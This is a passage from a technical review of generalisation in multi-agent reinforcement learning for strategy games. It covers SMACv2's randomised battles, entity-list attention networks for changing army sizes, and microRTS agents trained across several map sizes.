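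| 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | Good with QMIX, no learning with MAPPO |
| 5 Marines | 6 Marines | No good policy |
| 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | No good policy |
| 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | No good policy |
| 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | No good policy |

Open-loop policies did worse overall, but at least one of the two algorithms found a good open-loop policy in all but four battles. The enemy has more units in all four. The armies are equal in the battles where observations made no difference, so a fixed plan probably has more room for error there.

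This is possible because every game of a given battle starts in the same way. Suppose the next state is a fixed function of the current state and the units' actions, including the scripted enemy's response. A policy that always picks the same action in the same state then produces the same game every time:

s₁ = F(s₀, π(s₀)), s₂ = F(s₁, π(s₁)), and so on.

Since the starting state s₀ never changes, each action depends only on the timestep. Anyone could record the orders from one victory and replay them to win again. Finding a winning sequence may still be hard, because it can involve several units concentrating their fire or retreating at the right moment. But the agent doesn't have to know what to do in situations outside that sequence. Procgen agents trained on levels in a fixed order could also rely on a memorised sequence, and they learned almost nothing that applied to other levels.

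The open-loop policies did have one source of information about the battlefield, the action mask, which allows an attack only if the chosen enemy is within range. A policy that gives attacks a high probability at every step will therefore fire when an enemy arrives, even if it comes slightly early or late. This may have made the fixed plans less fragile, but the mask alone can't explain the result, because open-loop policies failed on the randomised battles with the same mask.

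### Predicting values with the features hidden

The open-loop policies show that an agent can win without most of its observations, but not whether ordinary agents ignore theirs. To test this, Ellis and colleagues used trained QMIX agents, three for each battle. They recorded thousands of games per agent, then trained a new network to predict the agent's team values from those recordings with some or all of the features set to zero.

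With every feature hidden, the new network could rely only on how far the game had progressed. Its error was still only 5 to 10% of the mean value for most of the game, and peaked at about 15%. The average error over the game was below 12% in every battle tested except 5 Marines against 6. Hiding the features raised the error by at most 7 percentage points compared with a network that received them all.

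This is weaker evidence of memorisation than the open-loop victories. A team that wins almost every game collects its rewards on much the same schedule, so its remaining return would be easy to predict from the time alone even if the units reacted to every enemy movement.

### What SMACv2 randomises

SMACv2 keeps the scripted opponent and the separate control of each unit but makes three changes.

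The first is random unit types. Each scenario uses one of StarCraft's three races, and the generator draws each unit's type independently with the probabilities below.

| Race | 45% each | 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | Stalker, Zealot | Colossus |
| Terran | Marine, Marauder | Medivac |
| Zerg | Zergling, Hydralisk | Baneling |

The unit types with a 10% probability are rare because they would otherwise dominate the battle. A Colossus is very powerful, a Medivac heals but can't attack, and a Baneling blows itself up. With many Banelings, agents learned to hide in the corners so that the enemy's Banelings might explode harmlessly. Both sides get the same mix of types, and the generator draws any extra enemy units with the same probabilities.

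The second change is random starting positions, in two forms. In a "reflect" start, the learning team's units appear at random places on one side of the map, and the enemy's units appear at the mirrored positions. In a "surround" start, the learning team begins in the centre, with enemies along the four diagonals.

SMACv2 uses each unit type's true sight and attack ranges, instead of a sight range of 9 and an attack range of 6 for every unit. The attack range is at least 2, because close-range units would otherwise have too much trouble attacking. Each unit also observes its own coordinates and the direction it is facing.

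Each race has five army sizes: 5 against 5, 10 against 10, 20 against 20, 10 against 11, and 20 against 23. This gives 15 scenarios. A new "map" here means a new arrangement of units, because the terrain is not generated.

Five units drawn from three types can form only 21 different teams, ignoring order, and twenty units can form 231. Stalkers and Zealots are each drawn with probability 0.45, so two Stalkers and three Zealots, the army from one of SMAC's fixed battles, come up in 10 × 0.45⁵, or about 18%, of five-unit Protoss games. Most of the variety therefore comes from the starting positions.

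### Results on the random battles

Ellis and colleagues trained four algorithms on each scenario for 10 million steps with three seeds. Besides QMIX and MAPPO, they used IPPO, in which each unit's critic receives only that unit's observations, and QPLEX, which is related to QMIX but combines the units' values more flexibly. They also trained an open-loop version of MAPPO.

The open-loop policy did not learn to play well in any of the 15 scenarios, including those where QMIX and MAPPO won often, because a fixed list of orders cannot work when the enemy may be on one side or on all four.

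QMIX generally did best. It clearly beat MAPPO in two Protoss scenarios, 20 against 20 and 10 against 11, and elsewhere it mostly reached a similar level with less training. MAPPO was still improving in several of the larger scenarios when training stopped, so its final scores may understate what it can learn. IPPO performed almost the same as MAPPO, which suggests that giving the critic the full state helped little. QPLEX did worse than QMIX in several scenarios, especially at 20 against 20.

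Win rates were very low when the enemy had extra units, especially when 20 units faced 23. Zerg scenarios were the hardest for every algorithm. When the armies were equal, going from 5 to 20 units per side barely changed the difficulty. This suggests that learning to command a large army is not much harder than learning to command a small one if the enemy grows equally. But the agents trained separately at each size, so the results do not show whether an agent trained with 5 units could command 20.

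Ellis and colleagues repeated the prediction test on the 5-against-5 scenarios. The table gives the prediction error as a percentage of the mean team value.

| Hidden features | Protoss | Terran | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| All information about allies | 10.2 | 14.5 | 20.2 |
| All information about enemies | 11.6 | 15.1 | 23 |
| Everything | 17.9 | 24.3 | 33 |

In SMACv2, hiding every feature added 12 to 18 percentage points to the error, compared with at most 7 in SMAC. The most informative single feature was the enemy's health. Part of the increase may reflect less predictable results, because an agent that loses many of its games has more varied returns, and the health of both armies shows which side is winning. The failure of the open-loop policies is clearer evidence that SMACv2 requires agents to use their observations.

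### Positions, unit types and hidden information

To find out which changes made the battles hard, Ellis and colleagues reversed each one separately. They tested only MAPPO on the 5-against-5 scenarios, again with three seeds.

Removing the random starting positions brought MAPPO's win rate close to 100%. Using only reflect or only surround starts made little difference compared with mixing them. Handling both seems to add little difficulty because an agent can tell them apart as soon as the game begins.

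They gave each army a single unit type instead of a random mix. For all three races, the learning side won much more often with the easiest single-type army than with the mixed one. But some types are easier to play against the scripted opponent, which tends to chase aggressively and can be lured out of position. Close-range units exploited this better than ranged ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having an easier unit type rather than from having only one.

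Ellis and colleagues conclude that unit types and positions together explain the difficulty. Judging from the experiments, random unit types seem hard mainly when positions are also random. Fixing only the positions raised the win rate to nearly 100%, which should not have happened if the mix of types were a serious obstacle by itself. This may not hold for larger armies, which allow many more combinations of unit types than the 21 possible with five units.

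The true sight and attack ranges made the battles only slightly harder. Memory had a larger effect. The standard agents, which use a recurrent network to carry information from one step to the next, did significantly better than agents without one. But the agents without memory still learned reasonable policies, so Ellis and colleagues attribute most of the difficulty to the range of situations rather than to hidden information. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) found SMACv2 a significant improvement on SMAC but saw room for environments that depend more on memory.

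A separate variant, the Extended Partial Observability Challenge, makes hidden information the main problem. The first unit to see an enemy can always observe it when it is in range. Each teammate gets one random draw for that enemy, with probability p of success, and if the draw fails, the teammate cannot see the enemy even at close range. The variant also removes the action mask, which would reveal which enemies are in range. With 6 units against 5, QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving some scenarios at p = 1, where every unit sees normally, but did poorly at p = 0. A team can therefore handle the random battles fairly well and still fail when its members have to infer what the others know. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (2026) objects that Ellis and colleagues provided no measure of how much useful information is hidden, and proposes some.

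### What stays the same between training and testing

SMACv2 uses the same unit probabilities in training and testing, so it is the mildest kind of transfer test, in which agents face new maps from the same generator. For example, no scenario trains an agent on armies with few Colossi and tests it on armies with many.

The generator also supplies a new battle for every training game, so there is no small training set on which the agent could do especially well. An agent that wins 40% of its test games should also win about 40% of new training games, apart from the effect of exploratory moves. The low win rates on SMACv2 show that the algorithms have trouble learning one policy for many situations, but they do not measure a loss of skill between training and testing. To measure that loss, researchers would have to train agents on SMAC's fixed battles and test them on random ones, but Ellis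 and colleagues trained new agents for SMACv2.

The number of units is also fixed within each scenario. *HiComm* (2026), which tests a method for communication between agents, correctly describes the team size as fixed, with only the type of unit in each slot changing. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Jo, Lee and Han, 2026) incorrectly lists unit numbers among the randomised properties and also mentions a gap between the training and test distributions, although all three of its SMACv2 scenarios have five units per side. Good results on SMACv2 are therefore no evidence that an agent can cope with a changing army size. Testing that requires other scenarios and often other networks.

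The enemy in SMACv2 always follows the same script, so an agent can still learn to exploit its habit of chasing. SMACv2 also does not support self-play. SMAC-Hard, a different benchmark, addresses this fixed behaviour by giving the enemy several scripts. Jo and colleagues tested on the two benchmarks separately, so their results do not show how random battles and varied opponents interact.

### Win rates in 2025 and 2026

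*Closed-Loop Vision-Language Planning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) reports that by early 2025 algorithms were close to perfect on SMAC, while published attempts at SMACv2 had confirmed that it was much harder. Researchers still used SMACv2 in November 2026, when *MASTARS* (2026) used it to test a method for learning from recorded games.

Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed recent comparison in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on the 5-against-5 scenarios for 3 million steps with five seeds. Before training, their method, LMAC, uses a language model to write a program that determines which messages the units send each other. The language model does not run during the games. The table shows win rates in percent for LMAC and four of the methods they compared it with.

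| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 61.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| QMIX, units share all their observations | 18.4 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| MAIC (units send messages that influence each other's values) | 63.8 | 51.9 | 38.6 |
| QMIX, every unit receives the full state | 64.8 | 56.4 | 40.1 |
| LMAC | 67.9 | 58.0 | 42.2 |

Race affects the win rate more than most improvements to the algorithm do. QMIX wins 27 percentage points more often with Terran than with Zerg, while LMAC raises QMIX's win rate by 6 to 10 points. LMAC's lead over QMIX with the full state is 2 to 3 points, which is within the variation between seeds.

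Giving every unit the full state raised QMIX's win rate by 3 to 8 percentage points. Even with nothing hidden, the agents lost more than a third of their games with Terran and about 60% with Zerg. This agrees with Ellis and colleagues' conclusion that hidden information is not the main obstacle in the standard scenarios.

Extra information can even lower the win rate, which fell to less than half that of ordinary QMIX when the units shared all their observations. Bae and colleagues argue that redundant information makes it harder for agents to work out the state of the battle. A longer input may also take longer to learn from, and 3 million steps is less than a third of the training that Ellis and colleagues used. The algorithms could therefore reach higher win rates with more training.

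Scores from different studies are hard to compare. QMIX won 36.8% of its 5-against-5 Protoss games in *MAGIC* (2026), but 48.4% in the study by Bae and colleagues. *MAGIC* introduces a training method based on how agents influence one another, which won 66.5% of these games, compared with 47.5% for MAPPO. This was a considerable improvement, but still well below the 83% to 98% that the new method won on five of the original SMAC battles, which are fixed.

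Better exploration may also raise win rates. Jo and colleagues' method tracks the second- and third-best joint actions and tries them regularly, so the team can switch quickly if one proves better. It beat the other methods in all three 5-against-5 scenarios, most clearly with Zerg and Protoss. However, the experiments that isolate the method's components used SMAC's fixed battles, so they don't show which component helps in random ones.

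A more flexible way of combining the units' values seems to help less. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents one that achieved a slightly higher return than QMIX on SMACv2 but a similar win rate. The paper treats return as the better measure because agents are trained to maximise it. But the agents are also rewarded for damage and kills, so, as in microRTS, a higher return does not necessarily mean more wins.

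Some new methods are still tested only on the original SMAC battles. *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication* (Amoh, Parker and Marrero, 2026) reports win rates on these battles 13 to 15 percentage points above those of an earlier communication method. Because each battle always starts the same way, the units may coordinate better in general, or they may only find a winning sequence of orders sooner.

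## StarCraft skirmishes with a changing number of units

SMACv2 draws new unit types and starting positions for every battle, but each of its scenarios keeps the same number of units. If an agent trained there with five units is given ten, its network may not run at all because its inputs and outputs no longer fit, or it may run but play badly. Entity-list networks have largely solved the problem of fit. There is less evidence about how well agents play with new unit counts, partly because many experiments with "varying" armies test only sizes that also occurred in training.

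### Inputs and outputs tied to one army size

In standard SMAC, a unit's observation is a list of numbers with a segment for every other unit. This gives 9 segments in a battle of 5 against 5 and 19 in a battle of 10 against 10. The network's first layer has separate weights for each segment, so after training on the smaller battle it has none for the ten additional units.

The outputs cause the same problem. A SMAC unit has six basic actions plus one attack for each enemy, which makes 11 outputs against five enemies and 16 against ten. The "attack enemy 3" output targets whichever unit occupies the third slot, and the network has to learn from experience that this output goes with the third enemy's segment of the input. An agent that has learned to finish off a wounded enemy in slot 3 has to learn the same thing again for slot 4. If it trained against five enemies, it has learned nothing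 about slot 6. Padding would let the network run, but the weights for the extra slots would be untrained.

### How an entity-list network works

*UPDeT* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presents a network for StarCraft battles that removes both limits. The network chooses actions for one unit at a time, in three steps.

It begins by turning each visible unit j into a vector, called an embedding:

eⱼ = W·xⱼ + b,

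where xⱼ contains the unit's position, health and other features. Every enemy goes through the same W and b, so a tenth enemy needs no new weights.

Next, the units attend to one another. Learned matrices turn each embedding into a query, a key and a value. With these stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and with d as the length of a key, the result is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax( QKᵀ / √d )·V.

For a single unit i, this means that the weight it gives to unit j is

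wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (exp(sᵢ₁) + exp(sᵢ₂) + …), with sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d.

The score sᵢⱼ is high when the query of unit i matches the key of unit j. The weights add up to 1, and the new embedding of unit i is the weighted average of all the values.

Finally, the same small output layer takes each enemy's final embedding and returns the value of attacking that enemy. The values of moving and stopping come from the acting unit's own embedding. The network therefore gains one output for each additional enemy, and what it learns about wounded enemies applies in every slot.

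This last step matters a great deal. When Hu and colleagues scrambled the pairing between attacks and enemies, the network did worse than an ordinary recurrent network. It also did worse when they merged all the embeddings into one before choosing an action. Attention lets a network process a list of any length, but attention alone did not produce a good policy here.

Representing the game as a list of entities does not by itself make a network independent of map size. Zwingenberger's microRTS agent applies one output layer with 7,176 parameters to each of its units, so it can handle units that appear and die during a game. But it encodes positions by cell number, and a network built for 256 cells has no code for cell 257. Zwingenberger trained separate networks for the 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 maps.

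### Why a network that runs may still play badly

Even when the network has the right number of inputs and outputs, a larger army changes what it computes. Suppose a unit gives one important enemy an attention score of 2 and every other unit, including itself, a score of 0. Since exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(0) is 1, the important enemy's weight in a battle of 5 against 5 is 7.39 / (7.39 + 9) = 0.45.

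| Battle | Units in the list | Weight of the important enemy | Weight of each other unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 against 5 | 10 | 0.45 | 0.061 |
| 10 against 10 | 20 | 0.28 | 0.038 |
| 20 against 20 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.022 |

To keep the weight at 0.45 in a battle of 10 against 10, the score would have to rise from 2 to about 2.75. An agent trained only on battles of 5 against 5 has never been rewarded for raising the score when there are more units.

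Attention also loses the number of units. If every unit in the list had an identical twin, all the weights would halve and the weighted average would stay the same. This helps if ten units should behave like five, but hurts if the number matters. Zwingenberger works around the problem in the critic, which estimates a value for each unit and uses both the sum and the mean of those values for each side. If five units are worth 1 each, the sum is 5 and the mean is 1. With ten such units the mean is still 1, but the sum is 10, which a critic trained on at most five units has not learned to interpret. The critic is not used in zero-shot play, but its errors would affect fine-tuning.

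Larger armies also make it harder to assign credit for a shared reward. If all units contribute equally and independently to the variation in the team's return, each accounts for a fifth of it in a team of five and a tenth in a team of ten. The rest is noise for that unit. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent In-Context Coordination via Decentralized Memory Retrieval*, describe a known consequence, the "lazy agent" problem, in which some units never learn to contribute because they cannot tell whether they did. This too is an obstacle to training at a new size, not to zero-shot play, which uses no rewards.

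Finally, a tactic may suit only one army size. Suppose five hits kill an enemy. Five units firing at the same target kill it in one volley without wasting a shot, but ten units waste half their shots when they could have killed two enemies. No change to the inputs or outputs corrects this, because the policy is doing what worked in training.

One remedy is to reassign units to targets for whatever army is present. Carion, Usunier and colleagues (2019), in *A Structured Prediction Approach for Generalization in Cooperative Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to score these assignments and used an optimisation procedure to choose the best one at every step. They trained it on small problems and reused it, without further training, on problems with more units than any it had trained on, including target selection in the original StarCraft. However, the method needs a central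 planner that commands all the units, and SMAC's units decide separately.

### From three Marines to seven

Hu and colleagues tested transfer between army sizes with Marines, the basic ranged soldiers. They trained UPDeT on battles of 3 against 3, continued on 5 against 5 and then moved to 7 against 7. In a second experiment, they went from 7 against 7 to 3 against 3.

With fine-tuning, UPDeT reached its final level in at most a tenth of the steps needed by a recurrent network that had gone through the same sequence, and in about a hundredth of the steps needed when training from scratch. The comparison with the recurrent network is a little unfair, because that network could keep only its memory cell when the army size changed and had to start again with untrained input and output layers. Much of UPDeT's lead therefore comes from keeping all its weights, which is a real advantage but not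 evidence of better tactics.

Hu and colleagues also tested the network at each new size before fine-tuning and report that it generalised well. These tests required extrapolation, since 5 and 7 Marines were more than the network had commanded until then, and 3 was fewer. But they were easy tests, because all the units are of one type and the two armies are equal. Hu and colleagues also class 3 against 3 and 8 against 8 Marines as easy battles. The per-cell network of Han and colleagues made a larger jump, from 5 units to 20, also with equal armies.

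UPDeT also did well in bigger battles, such as 20 Marines against 21, where the recurrent network needed almost twice as many parameters. But Hu and colleagues trained UPDeT on battles of that size, so this result does not measure transfer.

### Training on random subgroups

In football, an attacker who has broken through the defence has to beat only the goalkeeper, whether the match is five-a-side or full-sized. A player who can ignore the others can therefore use the experience in both. Iqbal, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2020) built REFIL, a training method that extends QMIX, on this idea in *Randomized Entity-wise Factorization for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

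For each recorded battle, REFIL splits all the units, friend and enemy, into two random groups. It then estimates two values for every unit of its own. One uses attention only within the unit's group, and the other uses attention only to units outside it. A mixing network combines all these estimates into a prediction of the team's return. The training loss is

L = (1 − λ)·L_full + λ·L_groups,

where L_full is the usual QMIX error with nothing hidden, L_groups is the error of the prediction from the random groups, and λ is 0.5. During play, the units use everything they can see.

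REFIL draws a probability p uniformly between 0 and 1, then places each unit in the first group with probability p, so all group sizes are equally likely. In a battle of 8 against 8, each size from 0 to 16 has probability 1/17. Tossing a fair coin for each unit would mostly produce groups of about eight. Because REFIL's groups vary more in size, training on a large battle also trains the network to evaluate small parts of one.

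Iqbal and colleagues first tried the method in a simple game where eight players have to gather in one place with their teammates and can ignore the other team. Random groups worked better than groups that matched the true teams, and random subgroups drawn from within the true teams worked best. Both ignoring irrelevant players and varying the subgroups therefore helped.

The StarCraft experiments used three sets of battles with 3 to 8 units on each side and random mixes of unit types. Training ran for 10 million steps with six seeds. REFIL had higher win rates in all three sets than the same attention network without random groups. Replacing attention with a plain average over the units gave poor results. Training on the random groups alone (λ = 1) taught the agent nothing useful, probably because it still has to act on everything it observes during play. REFIL took about 24 hours per run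 and the version without groups took 16, so REFIL's lead would be smaller at equal computing time.

All the test battles stayed within the training range of 3 to 8 units. Testing larger battles would have required changing the network, because its attack outputs are still tied to enemy slots. Each enemy gets a number at the start of the battle, and the network has one attack output per number, up to a fixed maximum. The network can accept inputs for more units, but it would have no output for attacking a ninth enemy.

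### New mixes of units in a team of ten

In *Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Mahajan, Samvelyan and colleagues (2022) studied theoretically what happens when an army changes in the number of its units or in what those units can do. Their experiments tested only changes in what the units can do.

Their theory describes each unit by a list of d abilities and by its influence on the game, with all the influences adding up to 1. It assumes that rewards and events depend linearly on the abilities. If a new unit with influence a joins the team, the best return the team can achieve changes by at most

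C · a · (largest difference between the new unit's abilities and the team's average),

where C = (s + γ·d·V) / (γ(1 − γ)). Here γ is the discount factor, s limits the reward per step and V is half the team's highest achievable value. There is a similar limit for removing a unit. A second result limits what the team loses by keeping a policy that was optimal for different teammates.

Suppose the only abilities are "is a Marine" and "is a Medivac". If a Medivac joins nine Marines and all ten units have equal influence, the limit is C × 0.1 × 1. If a tenth Marine joins instead, the limit is zero, because making the influences add up to 1 describes a team by its average ability and ignores its size. That is reasonable if the enemy also grows, but ten Marines have a clear advantage over nine against the same enemy.

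The limit can also be too loose to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and two abilities, the Medivac's limit is at least ten times the highest return the team could achieve. In a small foraging game where abilities affect only the rewards, the measured differences stayed within the limits, and the limit for a transferred policy was close to the measured difference.

Mahajan and colleagues' StarCraft experiments varied the mix of unit types but always gave each side ten units, with the enemy's army matching the agent's. In the easier Terran test, agents trained on 22 mixes of Marines, Marauders and Medivacs and were tested on 8 others. In the harder test, they trained only on armies with two unit types and were tested on armies with one or three. The experiments used four algorithms, including QMIX and MAPPO, with ordinary recurrent networks and five seeds.

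Win rates were low in the harder test, and changing the mix of unit types made battles much more difficult even when the agents had trained on that mix. Some generalisation gaps were small only because the agents did poorly on both the training and test sets. Telling units their teammates' types made little difference. When Mahajan and colleagues varied the units' health or accuracy instead, telling units their teammates' values did help, perhaps because a unit can use a number directly but has to learn what each type label implies.

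The difference between new combinations and new abilities is clearer in a hunting game where four players must combine enough strength to catch their prey. Knowing one another's strengths helped when the test teams were new combinations of familiar strengths. When players of strength 4 appeared after training with strengths of 1 to 3, the same information slightly lowered the score, so giving agents an unfamiliar value can be worse than leaving it out.

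### CodeCraft, a complete strategy game

StarCraft skirmishes give each side a ready-made army. In CodeCraft, by contrast, two players start with one "mothership" each, harvest minerals, build drones and fight, so the number of units changes throughout every game. Players see only what is near their own drones. Winter (2021), in *Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an entity-list agent for CodeCraft with PPO and self-play in about two days on one machine with four graphics cards.

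The network runs once for each of the agent's drones. Its inputs are lists of up to 15 allied drones, 15 enemy drones, 5 minerals and 5 map points that the agent has not visited for a long time. The active drone attends to all of them. Positions are relative to that drone and the direction it faces, so the network does not have to relearn the same manoeuvre for every part of the map. It chooses among 6 movements and 11 types of drone to build. Drones automatically fire at the nearest enemy, so the network does not have to choose targets, but this rules out some tactics.

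Winter found that agents that trained on the unmodified game often got stuck with poor armies or overly defensive play. He therefore varied several of its rules:

| What varied | How |
|---|---|
| Cost of each drone | Drones that the agent rarely built became cheaper, and popular ones became more expensive |
| Map size | Width and height were random, and the largest permitted area grew during training |
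| Damage to motherships | Up to 16 times normal at first, falling to normal |
| Starting units | In 30% of games, two smaller motherships instead of one large one |

The agent received the current costs as an input, and the variation in costs shrank during training. Across eight runs per setting, varying the costs improved results greatly. Agents trained without this variation did about as well against weak opponents but much worse against a strong earlier agent whose mix of drones countered theirs. Gradually enlarging the maps helped somewhat. Varying the damage to motherships made results worse when combined with any of the other changes. Randomisation apparently helped mainly by making the agent try all the drone types. The experiments did not test whether it also prepared the agent for larger armies.

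The finished agents won 90 to 98% of their games against one scripted program and about 70% against another, Destroyer. Destroyer builds a very large drone that never appeared in training, and the agents handled it clumsily. They also sent whole armies after its fast scouts and left their mothership undefended, because moving to an enemy's last known position had worked well in self-play. Both weaknesses involve unfamiliar units and behaviour rather than unit counts. The number of drones the network could observe stayed within the training range, because its input lists have the same limits in training and testing.

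Even without those limits, larger armies would need much more computation. Since positions are relative to each drone, the network has to process every object again for every drone, so doubling the number of drones and objects quadruples the work. Winter considered this acceptable for CodeCraft, but it becomes a serious obstacle in games with hundreds of units, such as Lux AI.

### Transfer between team sizes in 2025 and 2026

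Recent studies often train one network on recorded battles of several sizes and then test it on others. In *STAIRS-Former*, Jeon, Cho and Sung (2026) trained HiSSD, then the leading method of this type, on battles of 3, 5 and 10 Marines per side. They recorded its attention in battles of 3 and of 4, a new size within the training range. At both sizes, each unit spread its attention almost evenly over all units, so although the network could run at any size, it hardly used attention to pick out the units that mattered.

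Hu and colleagues, by contrast, saw that a UPDeT unit in a 3-against-3 battle attended most to the weakest enemy, which it was about to attack. HiSSD has one attention layer and UPDeT has two, and Jeon and colleagues blame this shallow design. Their own network applies attention repeatedly and keeps two memories, one that changes at every step and one that changes less often.

They also train it with "token dropout", which randomly removes units from the list but always keeps the acting unit and the target of a recorded attack. A recording with ten Marines per side therefore also provides shorter lists of many lengths. Jeon and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on both SMAC and SMACv2. But dropout can only shorten a list, so it prepares a network for battles smaller than the largest one in its training data, not larger ones.

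*DLM* (2026) trains a language model to choose actions and tests it on unseen SMAC and SMACv2 battles. The model did better the more a battle resembled the training data, and its win rates fell in the hardest SMACv2 battles. These tests introduce new unit types and unequal armies together, so they cannot be classified as inside or outside the training range by unit count alone.

*Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) varies the number of units the agent controls but keeps the army size fixed. In each SMAC battle with M units on the agent's side, the agent controls a random number from 1 to M − 1, and other policies control the rest. This tests cooperation with unfamiliar partners, at army sizes within the training range.

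The evaluation of MAICC, an in-context method by Jiang and colleagues, comes closest to a broad test of army size. The network adapts by reading examples of earlier games, while its weights stay fixed. Jiang and colleagues trained it on recordings of 5 against 5, 7 against 7 and 10 against 11, and tested it with a random number of allied units from 3 to 12. If all sizes were equally likely, four tests in ten used armies of 3, 4, 11 or 12 units, which are outside the training range of 5 to 10.

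The team plays 100 games on each new StarCraft task. During a game, each unit retrieves two earlier games that resemble its current situation and takes them as input along with its own recent observations. At first these games come from the training recordings. The recordings' share of the memory falls as exp(−4.6·t/100), where t is the game number. Halfway through, about 90% of the memory consists of the team's own games on the new task. To counter the lazy-agent problem, the method also estimates each unit's share of the team's reward and gives priority to examples in which both the team and that unit did well.

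The hardest test mixed all three races, random unit types and random starting positions. In the last of the 100 games, MAICC had an average return of 14.5, where a complete victory is worth 20. The return was 11.2 when its memory held only the training recordings and 12.2 when it held only its own games. It was 13.6 when MAICC chose examples by the team's return alone, so estimating individual contributions helped, but less than combining the two sources of memory did.

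These scores are returns, not win rates. They were measured after many games on the new task, so they reflect adaptation more than immediate transfer. Jiang and colleagues average over all army sizes, so an agent that did well with 5 to 10 units but failed with 12 could have the same score as one that was equally good at every size.

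## microRTS: one network trained on several maps

Unlike the StarCraft skirmishes, microRTS has an economy, and researchers can set the size and layout of the map. In *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scale Flexibility in Real-Time Strategy Games*, Lemos, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained one network on three map sizes and compared it with networks each trained on a single size.

### An agent for one map

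The network trained on several maps was based on the design of Huang and colleagues. Their best agent won 91% of its games on one 16 × 16 map, always starting in the top left corner.

Map size matters a great deal in microRTS because units take only simple orders. In StarCraft II, a player sends a worker to a mine, and the game finds the path and repeats the trip. A microRTS policy has to order every step. Walking between opposite corners takes 14 moves on an 8 × 8 map, 30 on a 16 × 16 map and 46 on a 24 × 24 map. An attack by the first few workers can decide a game on the smallest map, but on the largest the enemy has about three times as long to prepare. Larger maps also make rewards rarer. *Comparing Observation and Action Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning in μRTS* (Huang and Ontañón, 2019) notes that an agent may explore them for thousands of steps before a worker earns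 its first reward for harvesting.

The performance of Huang and colleagues' agent depended on the tactics it had faced in training, even on the map where it trained. In 18 of its 24 parallel training games, it played CoacAI, the scripted program that had won the 2020 microRTS competition, and in the other six it played three simpler programs. Agents trained against CoacAI alone often lost to WorkerRush, which just attacks with workers. The best agent had most trouble with Droplet, which usually destroyed its first barracks. The agent had rarely lost its barracks this way in training, and it kept trying to rebuild until it ran out of resources.

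The 91% agent chose orders for one unit at a time. The best agent with per-cell control, which chooses all orders at once, reached 89%, according to *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (2024). Lemos and colleagues used the per-cell version as their baseline and kept the scripted training opponents. An earlier attempt at self-play in the same software had not raised the win rate, possibly because of a bug that counted neutral resources as the opponent's whenever the agent was the second player.

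### A critic for any map size

The baseline's policy is convolutional and can process maps of different sizes. Its critic is tied to one map size because it flattens the convolutional output into a vector for a fully connected layer, which has separate weights for every value. A larger map produces a longer vector, and the layer has no weights for the additional values. PPO needs the critic only during training, so the policy could in principle play on a new map size but not train on it.

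Lemos and colleagues solved this with spatial pyramid pooling, a technique from image recognition, where pictures also differ in size. It divides the convolutional output into a fixed number of regions, called bins, and reduces each feature to one value per bin, usually the maximum. Larger maps have larger bins. The technique is called "pyramid" pooling because it can combine several sets of bins, from coarse to fine.

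Their standard critic uses a single set of 4 × 4 bins. *Towards a Scale-Invariant Reinforcement Learning Model for Real-Time Strategy Games* (Lemos, 2024), a master's thesis on the same project, lists the layers before the bins. These layers halve the map's height and width twice and produce 64 features for each remaining position.

| Map | Positions after two halvings | Values if flattened | Values after pooling into 4 × 4 bins |
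|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 2 × 2 | 256 | 1,024 |
| 16 × 16 | 4 × 4 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 24 × 24 | 6 × 6 | 2,304 | 1,024 |
| 32 × 32 | 8 × 8 | 4,096 | 1,024 |

The next layer has 128 units. Without the bins, it would need 256 × 128 = 32,768 weights for the smallest map and 2,304 × 128 = 294,912 for the 24 × 24 map. The bins fix the number at 1,024 × 128 = 131,072 for every map.

The values still don't mean quite the same thing on every map. An 8 × 8 map has only four positions left for 16 bins, so each position fills several bins. On a 24 × 24 map, 36 positions share the 16 bins, so some detail is lost. Neighbouring bins are 2 cells apart on the small map and 6 cells apart on the large one. The critic may therefore receive similar values for an enemy about to arrive on the small map and one still some way off on the large map.

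Lemos and colleagues also removed two of the four pairs of convolutional and pooling layers at the start of the network, and the matching layers of the policy, to save parameters. The new network therefore differs from the baseline in both its pooling and its number of layers, and either could be responsible when it does better.

Removing layers also shrinks the area of the map that affects each unit's orders. With the filter sizes in the thesis, that area is at most 17 cells wide around the unit. It covers all or nearly all of an 8 × 8 map, but does not reach the far corner of a 16 × 16 or 24 × 24 map.

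### One generalist against separate specialists

Lemos and colleagues trained one network, the generalist, on maps of 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 24 × 24 cells. They also trained a specialist for each map with the new network, and three more specialists with the baseline. Every agent trained for 300 million steps, then played 100 games per map against CoacAI. A win earned 1 point and a draw half a point, for a maximum score of 100.

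On the 8 × 8 map, the generalist scored 97, the new specialist 70 and the baseline 0. The table shows how many points each specialist scored above or below the generalist.

| Specialist | 8 × 8 | 16 × 16 | 24 × 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New network | −27 | +39 | +17 |
| Baseline | −97 | +36.5 | +3.5 |

The generalist averaged 76 points over the three maps and scored 97 on the smallest, so its scores on the two larger maps add up to 3 × 76 − 97 = 131. Since no specialist can score more than 100, the generalist must have scored between 48 and 61 on the 16 × 16 map and between 70 and 83 on the 24 × 24 map. The new specialists for these two maps use the same network but trained on one map each, and each scored at least 87 on its own map.

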